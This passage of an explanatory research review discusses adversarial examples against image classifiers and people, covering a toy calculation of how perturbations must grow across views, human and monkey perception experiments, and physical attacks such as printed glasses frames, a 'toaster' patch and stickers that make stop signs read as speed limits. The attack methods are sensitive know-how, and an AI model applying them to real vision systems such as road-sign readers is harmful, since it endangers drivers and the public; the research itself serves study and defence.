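Athalye and colleagues report that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation. For example, an attack that only has to survive rotation by up to 30 degrees needs a smaller perturbation than one that has to survive rotation, shifts and rescaling. Solid objects generally need larger changes than flat pictures. The researchers give no formula for how fast the required perturbation grows as the range of views widens, which matters because it could level off or keep growing.

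The following toy calculation, which is original to this report, extends the weighted sum that Luo and colleagues used to explain why cropping weakens an attack. Suppose that the observer judges by such a sum, and that the attack succeeds if it raises the total by at least m. Because the image is Mx + b, the attacker can convert the weights on the pixels in view k into weights on the spots of the surface. Call this list of surface weights wₖ. A change e to the paint raises the total in view k by wₖ·e, so an attack that works in all K views needs

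wₖ·e ≥ m for every k from 1 to K.

Suppose all K lists have the same length L and every pair has the same cosine r. The cosine is 1 if two views respond identically to the paint, 0 if their responses are unrelated, and −1 if every change that helps the attacker in one view hurts the attacker equally in the other.

For a single view, the smallest successful change points in the direction of w₁ and has length m/L. For K views, it points in the direction of the average of all the lists. Nothing smaller can work, because a change that raises the total by m in every view must also raise the average total by m. The average list has length L√((1 + (K − 1)r)/K), so the smallest change that works in every view is larger than the smallest change for one view by a factor of

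√(K / (1 + (K − 1)r)).

| Cosine r | 2 views | 9 views | 100 views | Limit for very many views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.34 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.73 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 2.24 | 3.03 | 3.16 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 3 | 10 | none |

When the views have something in common, the size of the attack needed soon levels off. With r = 0.25, an attack on nine views must be 1.73 times as large as an attack on one, and no number of further views can push this ratio above 2. A positive r means that all the lists share a common part. An attack on one view exploits everything the observer responds to in that view, while an attack on very many views has to rely on the common part alone, so adding another view of the same kind requires almost no increase in size.

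When the views have nothing in common (r = 0), the size of the perturbation an attacker needs keeps growing, but only as the square root of the number of views. Covering 100 unrelated views requires a perturbation ten times as large as one view does.

The calculation also compares planning for both views with simply strengthening a perturbation designed for one. Such a perturbation keeps only a fraction r of its effect in the other view, so the attacker has to multiply it by 1/r. If this explains the increase of 5 to 8 times that Luo and colleagues report for a cropped picture, r would lie between 0.125 and 0.2, and an attacker who planned for both views would need an increase of only about 1.3 times. Real networks are not linear, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they may help explain why the same movement seemed to give strong protection in 2015 and much less two years later.

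The formula overstates how much stronger a perturbation must look in the common case where two views show different parts of an object. The front and back of a turtle, for example, have no spots in common, so their lists of weights are unrelated and r is 0. The total length of the perturbation then grows by a factor of 1.41, but only because the attacker has painted twice as much surface. Neither side has to look stranger than it would if it were the only side painted. A viewer who walks around an object therefore makes the attacker paint more of it, whereas seeing the same patch at another size, angle or brightness can force the attacker to paint a stronger pattern there.

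### When the price becomes a barrier

No perturbation can work in every view if the lists of weights cancel out. With nine views this happens at r = −0.125, where the nine lists add up to zero. The changes that any perturbation makes to the nine totals then also add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. The required perturbation grows steeply as r approaches this value. At r = −0.1, nine views require a perturbation 6.7 times as large as one view does.

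The simplest example is the row of alternating weights in the earlier toy case, where a shift of one pixel gives r = −1, so two views are enough to stop the attack. If an attack has to work in every view of a larger set, a few conflicting views are enough to stop it, however well the others agree.

The observer also has to recognise the unaltered object, which rules out many kinds of conflict. Athalye and colleagues mention a case in which an attack is impossible, where the observer replaces every pixel with a random value. This removes any perturbation, but it also makes the object unrecognisable. Movement protects an observer only if it disrupts the perturbation and leaves the object recognisable. But recognising an object from many views means responding to something that stays the same across them, and an attacker can try to imitate whatever that is. An observer that recognises objects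 reliably from any side may therefore have a larger r, and be easier to attack from all sides, than one that learned each view separately.

The attacker faces a different barrier when the paint doesn't affect what the observer sees. The painted disc looks thin from the edge, whatever colours the attacker chooses. To fool an observer at that angle, the attacker would have to change the disc's shape, and would end up making a ball.

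Movement can also block an attack, by increasing the perturbation it needs, if the attacker can change each pixel only by a limited amount. Suppose an attack on a linear observer needs a change of 2 per pixel for a single view, and the limit is 32, the epsilon in the main experiment with briefly shown pictures. If the perturbation keeps its evenness as it grows, it can increase by a factor of 16, which is enough for 256 unrelated views. With r = 0.25, it would be enough for any number of views. If a single view already needs a change of 20, the perturbation can increase only by a factor of 1.6, and with r = 0.25 that is not enough for seven views.

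What limits the size of the perturbation depends on the target. When the target is a car, the attacker has to worry about people nearby. Athalye told Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine* that people would investigate a road sign that looked psychedelic. When the target is a person, a strange pattern is less of a problem, since someone can notice an odd texture without realising that it affects their judgement. The limit is instead that the perturbation must not be so large that it changes what the picture shows.

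### What the attacker has to know

EOT requires the attacker to know roughly which views the observer will have, how the object will look in each, and how the observer will respond. The range of views is often easy to guess, and a graphics program can show how the object looks in each. The observer's responses are harder to work out, because step 4 of the loop needs gradients.

An attacker who can't see a network's internals can estimate its gradients by querying it many times. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an attack that adds small random patterns to a picture, measures how each one changes the score of the wrong label, and shifts the picture in the direction that raises that score. Combining this method with EOT produced what the paper describes as the first transformation-tolerant adversarial examples made without access to a network's internals. The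 method still worked on a commercial system that returned only a short list of labels with scores that were hard to interpret.

A person could in principle answer the same kind of question, but each adjustment to the picture requires many answers, and EOT needs them for several views at a time. People get tired and bored, and they remember what they have already seen. They also tend to give one word where a network gives a score for every label, so most small changes to a picture would not change their answer or give the attacker any information.

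The remaining option is a transfer attack, but such attacks are already unreliable between networks. Luo and colleagues found that perturbations that were at most slightly visible cut accuracy to 10 to 20 per cent on the network they were designed for. On other networks, accuracy stayed at 40 to 60 per cent even in the worst case.

Movement may make an attack harder, but planning for it may also help the attack fool other observers. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) varies the perspective of the picture given to the network while designing the perturbation, whereas earlier methods only moved or reshaped the picture within its own plane. The resulting attacks transferred better to other networks than earlier ones did. The toy calculation suggests a possible reason. An attack on many views has to rely on features that matter to the observer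 in all of them, and other observers are more likely to use those features than the quirks of a single view. The evidence comes only from networks, which resemble one another much more than they resemble people.

### Fooling a network and fooling a person

The probability P in the EOT objective is the probability that one particular network gives the wrong label. The loop raises P without measuring whether a person would see a rifle. If anything, the penalty on visible differences makes that less likely, because it keeps the altered turtle looking like the original. Athalye and colleagues count an example as adversarial only if it is still clearly identifiable as the original object. They rely on the size of the perturbation to ensure this, and note that some changes are noticeable.

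The printed turtle therefore refutes the general claim that no fixed pattern can keep fooling an observer who moves, but it doesn't show how much movement protects people. In the toy calculation, r depends on both the object and which features the observer responds to in each view. A pattern that has the same effect on one network from every side could affect a person differently from each side, or not at all.

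Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 106 of these adversarial objects, including turtles, oranges and baseballs. They analysed answers from 368 people, who each saw about half of the objects, with three still views of each. The researchers told participants that a machine sometimes labelled images in surprising ways, and asked them to guess which of two labels it had given. One was the machine's actual label and the other came from a different object in the set. Five example photographs accompanied each label. For 78 per cent of the objects, people picked the machine's label more often than chance, and 83 per cent of participants did better than chance overall.

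The participants only had to say which of two wrong answers fitted the texture better, so these figures don't mean that people were right 83 per cent of the time, let alone that they mistook an orange for a power drill. Zhou and Firestone had also picked objects that the network mislabelled with more than 95 per cent confidence from at least three views, and they showed people the three most convincing of these.

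Even so, the result would fit the idea that an attack on many views has to use features that resemble the target. Zhou and Firestone similarly conjecture that if a perturbation is visible, robust and transferable, and the system under attack recognises objects about as well as people do, people will tend to see a resemblance to the wrong label. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much people and networks agree. In its experiments, people agreed with networks only weakly on adversarial images, and at close to chance levels once the researchers controlled for factors such as the choice of images and labels. Much of the remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features.

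If the conjecture is right, an attacker who plans for a person's movements will tend towards patterns that the person can see and interpret. The attack would then be more relevant to human vision, but also easier to recognise as paint on a turtle. Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without appearing to be one. The network in these experiments had to choose a single label from a fixed list, whereas a person can notice something rifle-like in the markings and still say that the object is a turtle.

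## The view that human resistance does not depend on eye movements

The third view is that people resist adversarial examples because of what their brains have learned to respond to, and that they would resist about as well if their eyes stayed still. A person who notices something rifle-like in the turtle's markings but still calls it a turtle may not have needed to move at all.

If eye movements are what protects people, an attack should fool them easily when they can't move their eyes and have little effect when they can. If the protection comes from elsewhere, letting people move their eyes should hardly change how well an attack works. An attack that fails when people keep their eyes still is evidence that some of their resistance doesn't depend on movement, while one that succeeds when they look around freely shows that eye movements weren't enough to stop it.

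### Pictures that vanish before the eyes can move

The experiment by Elsayed and colleagues tests the first half of the movement prediction because it flashed pictures too briefly for people to make a saccade. Each participant sat 61 centimetres from a screen and looked at a cross in the middle. A picture 14.2 degrees wide then appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. Vision researchers use such patterns, called masks, to cut short the brain's processing of a picture. The participant pressed one of two buttons to say, for example, whether the picture showed a cat or a dog.

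Some of the pictures were unaltered. Others carried a perturbation towards the other label, with an epsilon of 32. In a third set, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. A flipped perturbation is just as strong and has much the same texture, but no longer lines up with the object. The researchers tested both versions on two networks they had kept out of the design process. The flipped version changed the networks' answers on fewer than 1.5 per cent of pictures, whereas the unflipped attacks succeeded 57 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of picture and the test.

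People also made more errors with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval). The effect size was 0.66, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Experiment 1 in that paper is the 2018 experiment, with the same 38 people, so the two papers are only one piece of evidence on this point.

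Not everyone showed the effect. Many participants worked with more than one pair of labels (cat and dog, spider and snake, broccoli and cabbage), so there were 91 combinations of participant and label pair. In 30 of these, the participant did no worse with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one.

In another test, neither of the available answers was correct. The researchers showed people, say, an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and an epsilon of 40, and asked whether it was a cat or a dog. People chose the attacker's label more than half the time for all three pairs. The perturbation must have carried some information about the target, because simply spoiling the picture would not have favoured one wrong answer over the other. The bias was statistically significant among the faster answers but not among the slowest third. Further thought may correct the error, or people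 may just have taken longer over pictures that gave them no clear impression.

People were still much harder to fool than a network, even with hardly any chance to move their eyes. This favours the third view, but the gap may also be due to the experiment's reliance on a transfer attack. A better one might have fooled the same people in the same viewing time.

### Pictures that people can study for as long as they like

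Elsayed and colleagues believed that their pictures did not generally fool people who had plenty of time. Their evidence was slight. They invited readers to judge the pictures for themselves, and they surveyed 13 participants by email about a picture of a spider that people who saw it briefly had often taken for a snake.

They offered two explanations for the difference. People with more time may really be more robust, because feedback and sideways connections in the visual cortex have time to correct the first impression. Or people may remain highly vulnerable to some attacks, but attacks designed on networks without such connections don't transfer to a brain that has had time to use them. Neither explanation involves eye movements, although the researchers list saccades among the differences between people and networks.

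A later test casts some doubt on the difference itself. Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 other people the cat and dog task with no time limit. The error rate was 13.5 per cent with the upright perturbation and 8.9 per cent with the control. This gap of 4.6 percentage points is within the range of 4 to 9 points for the flashed pictures, so unlimited viewing may have removed little of the effect. The comparison is rough, because the participants were different and saw only one of the three pairs of labels.

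The researchers drew a more cautious conclusion. A perturbation with an epsilon of 32 may hide the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped version hides less important parts. Looking for longer can't reveal a detail that the perturbation has covered. If this is the reason for the extra errors, some of the effect in the flash experiment also came simply from hiding detail.

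To avoid both problems, they designed experiments with weaker perturbations and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. The pictures stayed on the screen until they answered. Epsilon was 2, 4, 8 or 16, and about 390 people took part in each of three experiments:

- In Experiment 2, the researchers altered one version of a photograph to look more like its true class to a network, and the other to look less like it.
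- In Experiment 3, they altered a photograph towards a wrong class and compared it with a version that had the same perturbation flipped from left to right.
- In Experiment 4, they altered the two versions towards two different wrong classes, such as a cat and a truck.

In all three experiments, people chose the networks' favoured version more often than chance. Averaged over the four attack strengths, the bias was 3 to 5 percentage points above 50 per cent in Experiment 2 and 5 to 7 points in the other two. It grew with epsilon but was already reliable at an epsilon of 2. At that strength, people in Experiment 4 chose the attacker's target on 52 per cent of trials, while a network not used to build the attack chose it on 85.3 per cent. The network's bias above chance was almost 18 times as large. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) put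 the human bias at this strength at 2 to 3 per cent.

Each of the three experiments has a different weakness. In Experiment 2, the perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like only because it sharpens the picture. In Experiment 3, the upright perturbation was more noticeable than the flipped one, although a control suggested that people did not choose on that basis. Experiment 4 deals with both problems, because different people saw the same pair of pictures and their choices depended on which question they had to answer. But it is strange to ask which of two versions of an omelette looks more like a cat, since neither does. Participants typically felt that their choices were arbitrary, according to *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024).

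These results rule out a strict version of the movement view, in which free viewing completely removes the effect of a perturbation. They are much weaker evidence against a version in which free viewing only makes the effect small. The effect was small, and the task was unusually sensitive because both pictures showed the same object, so people could not use the true class to choose between them. When people had to name the object in a single picture, they made relatively few errors even at an epsilon of 16.

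The researchers had also planned for changing views, because their participants worked at home with different screens and viewing distances. They used expectation over transformation to design perturbations that would still work after rotations of up to 30 degrees, reductions to as little as half size and shifts of up to a quarter of the picture's width. The perturbations that worked under free viewing were therefore designed to tolerate such changes, and an ordinary perturbation might have had less effect or none.

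The 2018 team had suspected that the eye-like blurring layer in front of each network was important, partly because a single cat picture looked less like a dog when they designed the perturbation without the layer. In the larger study, Veerabadran and colleagues detected no reliably strong increase in human bias from adding the layer. Matching the eye's blur may therefore matter less for an attack on people than matching the features the brain uses.

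Veerabadran and colleagues suggest four reasons why people are so much less affected than networks. People learn from richer experience than a collection of photographs, use vision for many purposes besides labelling, represent the three-dimensional structure of a scene, and have connections in the visual cortex that carry signals backwards and sideways. All four would apply even to a person whose eyes were still, although movement may well have helped that person learn about three-dimensional structure. The protection could then come from years of moving about the world without depending on movement during the attack.

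### Weaker eyes or different features

Even if people resist adversarial images without moving their eyes, the reason could still lie in the eye. Zhou and Firestone argue that people may miss perturbations like the one in the panda picture because their acuity and contrast sensitivity are limited, not because they recognise objects differently. On this account, a brain that received the image file directly might make the same mistake as the network.

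*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) argues against this. Some attacks visibly change the colour of a whole picture or the pose of an object, yet people still do not make the network's error. The paper concludes that networks often rely on visible features that people ignore.

They also object to how Zhou and Firestone measured agreement between people and networks. In one experiment, people saw handwritten digits that a network had misread and guessed the network's answer. Zhou and Firestone used the share of participants who did better than chance, which was 89 per cent. On average, though, participants picked the network's answer only 16 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent expected by chance. For the solid objects with adversarial textures, average agreement was about 60 per cent, with 50 per cent expected by chance.

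Even this agreement depended on which wrong answers were available. One abstract picture contained a glowing orange curve, which a network confidently labelled "volcano". That label is easy to guess if the other choices are unrelated objects, but Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can have an orange curve. Over ten such pictures, people agreed with the network 49.8 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5 per cent when they were similar, where chance was 25 per cent. They then tested pictures that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. With similar alternatives, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance.

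This means that an attack can transfer between networks without coming any closer to fooling people. However, most of these pictures were abstract patterns, so the results don't directly measure how well people resist a change to an ordinary photograph. Dujmović and colleagues accept that the effect in the flash experiment is real but point out that it is small, since human accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent.

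Their criticism also applies in part to the later experiments with pairs of pictures. In Experiment 4, people's choices changed with the question, which shows that the perturbation carries some information about its target. It doesn't show that this information is anything like "cat". An edge or a patch of texture that is slightly more common in cats than in trucks would be enough to produce a bias of two percentage points. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people tended to prefer perturbations with stronger edges, although the correlation was weak (0.16).

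### Neurons in a monkey with its eyes still

Experiments on monkeys can more directly examine the features the brain uses. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, designed perturbations for individual recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway the brain uses to recognise objects. The monkey kept its gaze still while each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a grey mask for another 100.

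The researchers in this experiment knew far more about their target than anyone attacking a person does. They fitted a network to the responses of 21 neural sites and used it to design perturbations. They then showed these to the monkey, refitted the network to the new responses, and repeated the process over six days. For the smallest perturbations, the effect on the neurons grew by a factor of 2.7 between the second day and the sixth.

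They measured the size of a perturbation as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a size of 1 means a root-mean-square change of about 0.7 on the 0 to 255 scale. A perturbation of that size is smaller, by this measure, than turning one pixel from black to white. In a separate test, people who compared the altered and original pictures noticed the difference barely more often than chance.

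The neurons were about ten times less sensitive than the units of a standard network, but slightly more sensitive than the units of networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means learning from pictures that have already been attacked. The researchers could only approximate the brain, so a perfect attack would have affected the neurons even more.

Guo and colleagues could also reverse a site's preferences. They altered pictures from the site's least preferred category with changes of size 10, or an average of about 7 per pixel value, and raised its response to 310 spikes a second. Pictures from its most preferred category normally produced 216 spikes a second. The altered pictures usually did not look like the most preferred category.

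Guo and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem hard to reconcile with the robustness of human vision. They suggest that recognition may be less robust than it appears, or that the brain may correct the error afterwards, by combining the responses of many neurons or in a later area. Eye movements could be one way to make this correction, since each fixation gives the neurons a new image. Guo and colleagues didn't test this, because the monkey's eyes were still throughout. A large change in one site's response also doesn't mean that the monkey would have misidentified the object.

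Yuan and colleagues earlier found that perturbations could shift the judgements of monkeys and people towards a chosen category. Guo and colleagues note that those perturbations were clearly visible, with sizes between about 21 and 43. They object similarly to the human flash experiment, where an epsilon of 32 corresponds to a size of 48.7. They say that above a size of about 20, an attacker can fool people simply by pasting the target object into the picture.

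### Perturbations that people do not resist

If human recognition is less robust than it appears, the right perturbation should fool people too. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this using adversarially trained networks. The 119 online participants pressed a button in the middle of the screen and then saw a picture there for 200 milliseconds, without a mask. After a short blank, they chose one of nine animal categories.

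Perturbations designed on a standard network had almost no effect on people. With perturbations of size 30 (an average change of about 20 per pixel value) designed on an adversarially trained network, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance.

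As a control, the researchers blended each picture with a photograph of the target animal, up to the same limit as the perturbations. This had no effect, so the perturbations must have been much more efficient than blending. People were still more robust than the networks, and typically needed about twice the perturbation strength for the same effect.

The comparison between the two kinds of perturbation is the best evidence for the third view. The viewing time, the task and the limit on the size of the change were the same for both. The viewing time was 200 milliseconds, which gave people little opportunity to move their eyes. They resisted one kind of perturbation almost completely and the other hardly at all, so the difference must come from what the perturbations contained.

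It follows that people don't need eye movements to resist the usual kind of adversarial perturbation, and that whatever protects them from it doesn't protect them from every kind. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore the fragile features that a small perturbation can reverse. To fool such a network, an attacker has to change larger and more stable features, and people seem to rely on many of the same ones.

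One objection is that the attacker may have changed what the pictures show. Guo and colleagues say that pasting in another object becomes possible at a perturbation size of 20, and Gaziv and colleagues used 30. They chose 30 because random changes of that size do not affect human recognition, but a designed change of the same size may not leave the animal intact. The perturbations also worked on pure noise, where people reported the target animal 70 per cent of the time. The noise contained no animal to misidentify, so at least some of the perturbations must have drawn a rough picture of the target.

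The objection weakens the claim that people were fooled, but the result is still relevant to whether eye movements protect human vision. If Luo and colleagues' explanation is right, a pattern that looks like part of a frog should keep its effect when the eyes move.

### Viewing time and eye movements change together

None of these experiments isolates the effect of eye movements, because the time available for processing changes along with them. The table shows how the main experiments differ in both.

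| Experiment | Viewing time | After the picture | Room for saccades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, people | 63 or 71 ms | Noise masks | None |
| Guo and colleagues, monkey | 100 ms | Grey mask | None |
| Gaziv and colleagues, people | 200 ms | Blank screen | Very little |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, people | Until they answered | Next trial | Unlimited |

If an attack fools people who see an image briefly but fails when they have several seconds, either eye movements or feedback in the visual cortex could explain the failure. People make perhaps ten fixations in that time, but the feedback connections also have time to act on the first one. Veerabadran and colleagues ran both brief, masked versions and untimed versions of their paired-picture experiments, but comparing them doesn't separate the two explanations.

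A mask makes the problem worse by interrupting the processing that can continue in the brain for a while after a picture disappears. A picture shown for 200 milliseconds without a mask therefore allows much more processing than one shown for 63 milliseconds with a mask, although neither gives the viewer much chance to look around. The failure of the standard perturbations in the nine-animal task shows that people can resist them with almost no eye movement, but they may have needed the extra processing time to do so.

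In follow-up experiments, Gaziv and colleagues varied the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds and found that the disruption stayed largely the same. Longer viewing allows more processing and more eye movement, both of which should help the viewer if they have any effect. The simplest conclusion is that neither offers much protection against this kind of perturbation, at least within 800 milliseconds.

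However, that was a weak test of eye movements. At the pace Cronin and colleagues recorded, 800 milliseconds leaves time for about two saccades. The pictures were also only about 6 degrees wide, so a person looking at the centre would have seen most of the picture fairly sharply, and a saccade within it would have revealed little new. The participants worked online, and the researchers don't describe any eye tracking that would show whether they moved their eyes.

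### An experiment that would separate the two

An experiment with matched viewing times could show every picture for two seconds, which allows five or six fixations at the rate that Cronin and colleagues measured. Each picture should fill 20 degrees or more, so that each saccade brings a different part into sharp view. An eye tracker would divide the trials into four conditions:

1. The viewer looks around freely.
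2. The viewer keeps looking at the centre, and the experimenter discards any trial with a saccade.
3. The viewer moves their eyes, but the screen shifts the picture by the same amount after each saccade, so that the same part stays in sharp view.
4. The viewer looks at the centre while the picture jumps, as if the viewer had made someone else's saccades.

The third condition cancels the effect of eye movements on the image, and the fourth produces that effect without the movements. If people resist the attack in the first and fourth conditions but not in the other two, the changing image protects them. If they resist only in the first, the protection must depend on choosing where to look. In the third condition, the screen should correct for saccades but not for drift, so that the image does not fade.

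Each condition needs pictures with an upright perturbation and pictures with a flipped one. People who can't move their eyes will probably make more errors even on unaltered pictures, because they see part of the object only in their blurry peripheral vision. Comparing upright with flipped perturbations within each condition would keep these extra errors from being attributed to the attack.

The experiment should also include perturbations designed for a gaze fixed at the centre, and others designed to work wherever the viewer looks. The three views predict different effects of letting the eyes move:

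| Perturbation designed for | Movement protects | Movement only raises the price | Something else protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gaze position | Far fewer errors | Far fewer errors | Little change |
| Many gaze positions | Far fewer errors | Errors remain, if the perturbation is large enough | Little change |

These predictions differ only if the perturbation affects people when their eyes are still. Standard perturbations hardly affected people in 200 milliseconds, so there would probably be no effect for eye movements to remove. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks would be better, preferably at sizes well below 30, so that the original object remains clear. In the 2023 study, a size of 9 was enough to make people report a chosen wrong animal more than 10 per cent of the time.

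An experiment like this would be feasible. Suppose that an attack raises the error rate from 8.9 to 13.5 per cent when the eyes are still, the same increase as in the untimed cat and dog task, and that free movement removes the effect completely. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the first two conditions would then require about 1,300 trials for each combination of condition and perturbation, or about 5,300 in all. This assumes that all trials are independent, which repeated answers from one person are not. In the flash experiment, 38 people completed at least 140 trials each, or at least 5,320 in total. If movement only halved the effect, the experiment would need about four times as many trials.

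Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tested monkeys in something close to the fourth condition. They photographed 12 ordinary scenes and cut eight crops from each to imitate what the eye would see as it jumped around the scene. The monkeys kept their eyes still while the crops appeared one after another, each for about 180 milliseconds, with 20-millisecond gaps.

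The researchers tried to push the activity of a group of neural sites in a chosen direction without otherwise disturbing it. They tested 11 directions, which together spelled "MIT" when the change at each site was plotted. The letters were recognisable in the monkeys' responses, although less clear than the network had predicted. Rapid changes of view therefore did not stop the attack from working.

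In related tests with unconnected photographs, the intended change in neural activity was about two and a half times as large as the unintended changes for a single picture, and about five times as large when Gaziv and colleagues averaged over many pictures. The unintended changes differed from picture to picture, so averaging partly cancelled them out. The brain might also partly cancel them out when it combines several fixations, and a series of views would then make the attack more precise.

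But the researchers designed a new perturbation for every crop. An attacker would need a display that tracks the person's eyes to do this, because a print or an ordinary photograph carries the same perturbation at every fixation. The researchers also used their network to test whether one fixed perturbation, added to any picture, could push the neurons in a chosen direction, and it generally predicted no net effect. This is weak support for the movement view, because the perturbation had to work on unrelated photographs, which is much harder than working on several views of one scene. They also did not test the prediction on the monkeys.

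The researchers could test a fixed picture with a small change to the procedure. They could design one perturbation for a whole photograph, cut all eight crops from the altered version, and compare the neural responses with those to eight crops that were each perturbed separately. If the fixed perturbation had much less effect, they could design another to work across all eight crops and measure how much of the lost effect it restored. Neural recordings would not show how people would identify the picture, but the researchers could also show people the same crops for the same 1.6 seconds.

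## How much larger physical attacks on networks have to be

An attacker who can edit an image file needs to change it very little to fool a network. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, altered photographs of 20 people by an average of 1.7 per pixel on the 0 to 255 scale, and a face-recognition network misidentified every one. When they printed and scanned perturbations, that process alone introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times the change that had fooled the network. Some of these errors would cancel out, but they still expected a printed version of the attack to fail.

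### What a camera destroys before anyone moves

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether ordinary perturbations still work when photographed. They printed altered and unaltered photographs on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light. They pointed the phone roughly straight at the page, and a program cropped and straightened each picture, so the viewpoint hardly changed.

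They compared several attacks. The "fast" attack moves every pixel value by the full epsilon in a single step, in the direction that makes the correct label less likely. The "least likely class" attack takes many small steps towards the label that the network rates least probable. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the network labelled correctly.

| Attack | Epsilon | Altered file | Photograph of altered print | Photograph of unaltered print |
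|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 35.3 | 54.5 | 65.7 |
| Fast | 16 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 79.8 |
| Least likely class | 2 | 20.6 | 68.6 | 71.6 |
| Least likely class | 16 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

The fast attack needed an epsilon of 16 to do as much damage in photographs as it did in files with an epsilon of 2. The perturbation therefore had to be at least eight times as large to work through a camera, since an epsilon below 2 might have done as much damage to the files. This factor is rough because each row of results used a different random set of 102 pictures. The least likely class attack was much stronger on files, but it lost most of its effect in photographs even at an epsilon of 16.

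The least likely class attack survived photographing less often when Kurakin and colleagues used only the most promising pictures, those that the network mislabelled with at least 80 per cent confidence. At an epsilon of 16, photographing undid 87.5 per cent of these attacks, compared with 72.2 per cent for random pictures. The researchers suggest that the attack reaches high confidence by relying on exact combinations of pixel values, which a camera doesn't preserve. In separate tests on image files, changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the attacks, while blur, noise and image compression undid up to 80 or 90 per cent of those made in many small steps.

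The finest perturbations can therefore fail even when the observer keeps still.

### Fewer pixels, changed more

An attacker can make an attack work through a camera by changing a small area strongly instead of the whole picture slightly. Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on paper and attached them to the front of a pair of glasses. The frames covered about 6 per cent of the face image that the network received.

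To find a pattern that would survive small movements, they designed it to work on a set of photographs of the wearer. In each round of the design, they also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees. They penalised colours that their printer couldn't reproduce, and they penalised roughness, defined as

Σ √[(r(i,j) − r(i+1,j))² + (r(i,j) − r(i,j+1))²],

where r(i,j) is the change to the pixel in row i and column j. A pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next has a very high roughness score. The penalty thus discourages exactly the kind of pattern that a shift of one pixel can reverse, and favours broad patches of colour.

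Three of the researchers wore the frames at a fixed distance from a camera, in a room without outside windows, and changed their pose slightly between photographs. In five of six tests, the network failed to recognise the wearer in at least 97 per cent of photographs. In the sixth, the frames never worked at first, but they succeeded in 80 per cent of photographs after the researchers enlarged them to 10 per cent of the picture. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable, with success rates from 16 to 100 per cent. One 41-year-old man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88 per cent of photographs, but in only 48 per cent when the system rejected uncertain matches.

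In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a conspicuous round sticker to make networks label any scene "toaster". They used expectation over transformation, but averaged over different photographs as well as over the sticker's position, size and rotation. One network labelled a tabletop scene "banana" with 97 per cent confidence, then "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence once the sticker was placed beside the banana.

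Success depended on how much of the picture the sticker filled, and Brown and colleagues report the success rates as curves. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) reproduced the attack with circles at 5 per cent of the image size. The sticker also worked on a phone app whose network Brown and colleagues had not used to design the sticker, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. They advise keeping the printed sticker within 20 degrees of upright, so it did not work from every angle.

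Road signs require a wider range of views. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) is by the team whose stop signs Lu and colleagues ran through two detectors. The team photographed signs at various distances and angles, added artificial variations, and designed one pattern for the whole collection. To find the places where a sign was most vulnerable, they first designed a perturbation that could cover the whole sign, favouring designs that changed few pixels. They then designed stickers for those places.

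They tested each sign from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away, some up to 60 degrees to the side. A poster with a pattern they call subtle made their classifier label the sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions. Black and white stickers resembling abstract art also fooled that classifier from all 15, and a second classifier from 12. Stickers that spelled "LOVE" and "HATE" succeeded from 10. Four of their five failures were at the closest distance, including one from straight ahead, so this pattern too worked better from farther away. When the researchers drove towards the signs, the poster fooled the first classifier in every sampled frame. The art stickers fooled it in 84.8 per cent of frames, and the second classifier in 87.5 per cent.

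The poster shows that an attack can work across a wide range of views without a conspicuous change. But its target was easy, since the classifier distinguished only 17 kinds of sign and the researchers cropped every image to the sign by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the success rate of the art stickers fell from 100 to about 70 per cent on the first classifier and from 80 to about 60 per cent on the second.

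### Commercial cars and models that read

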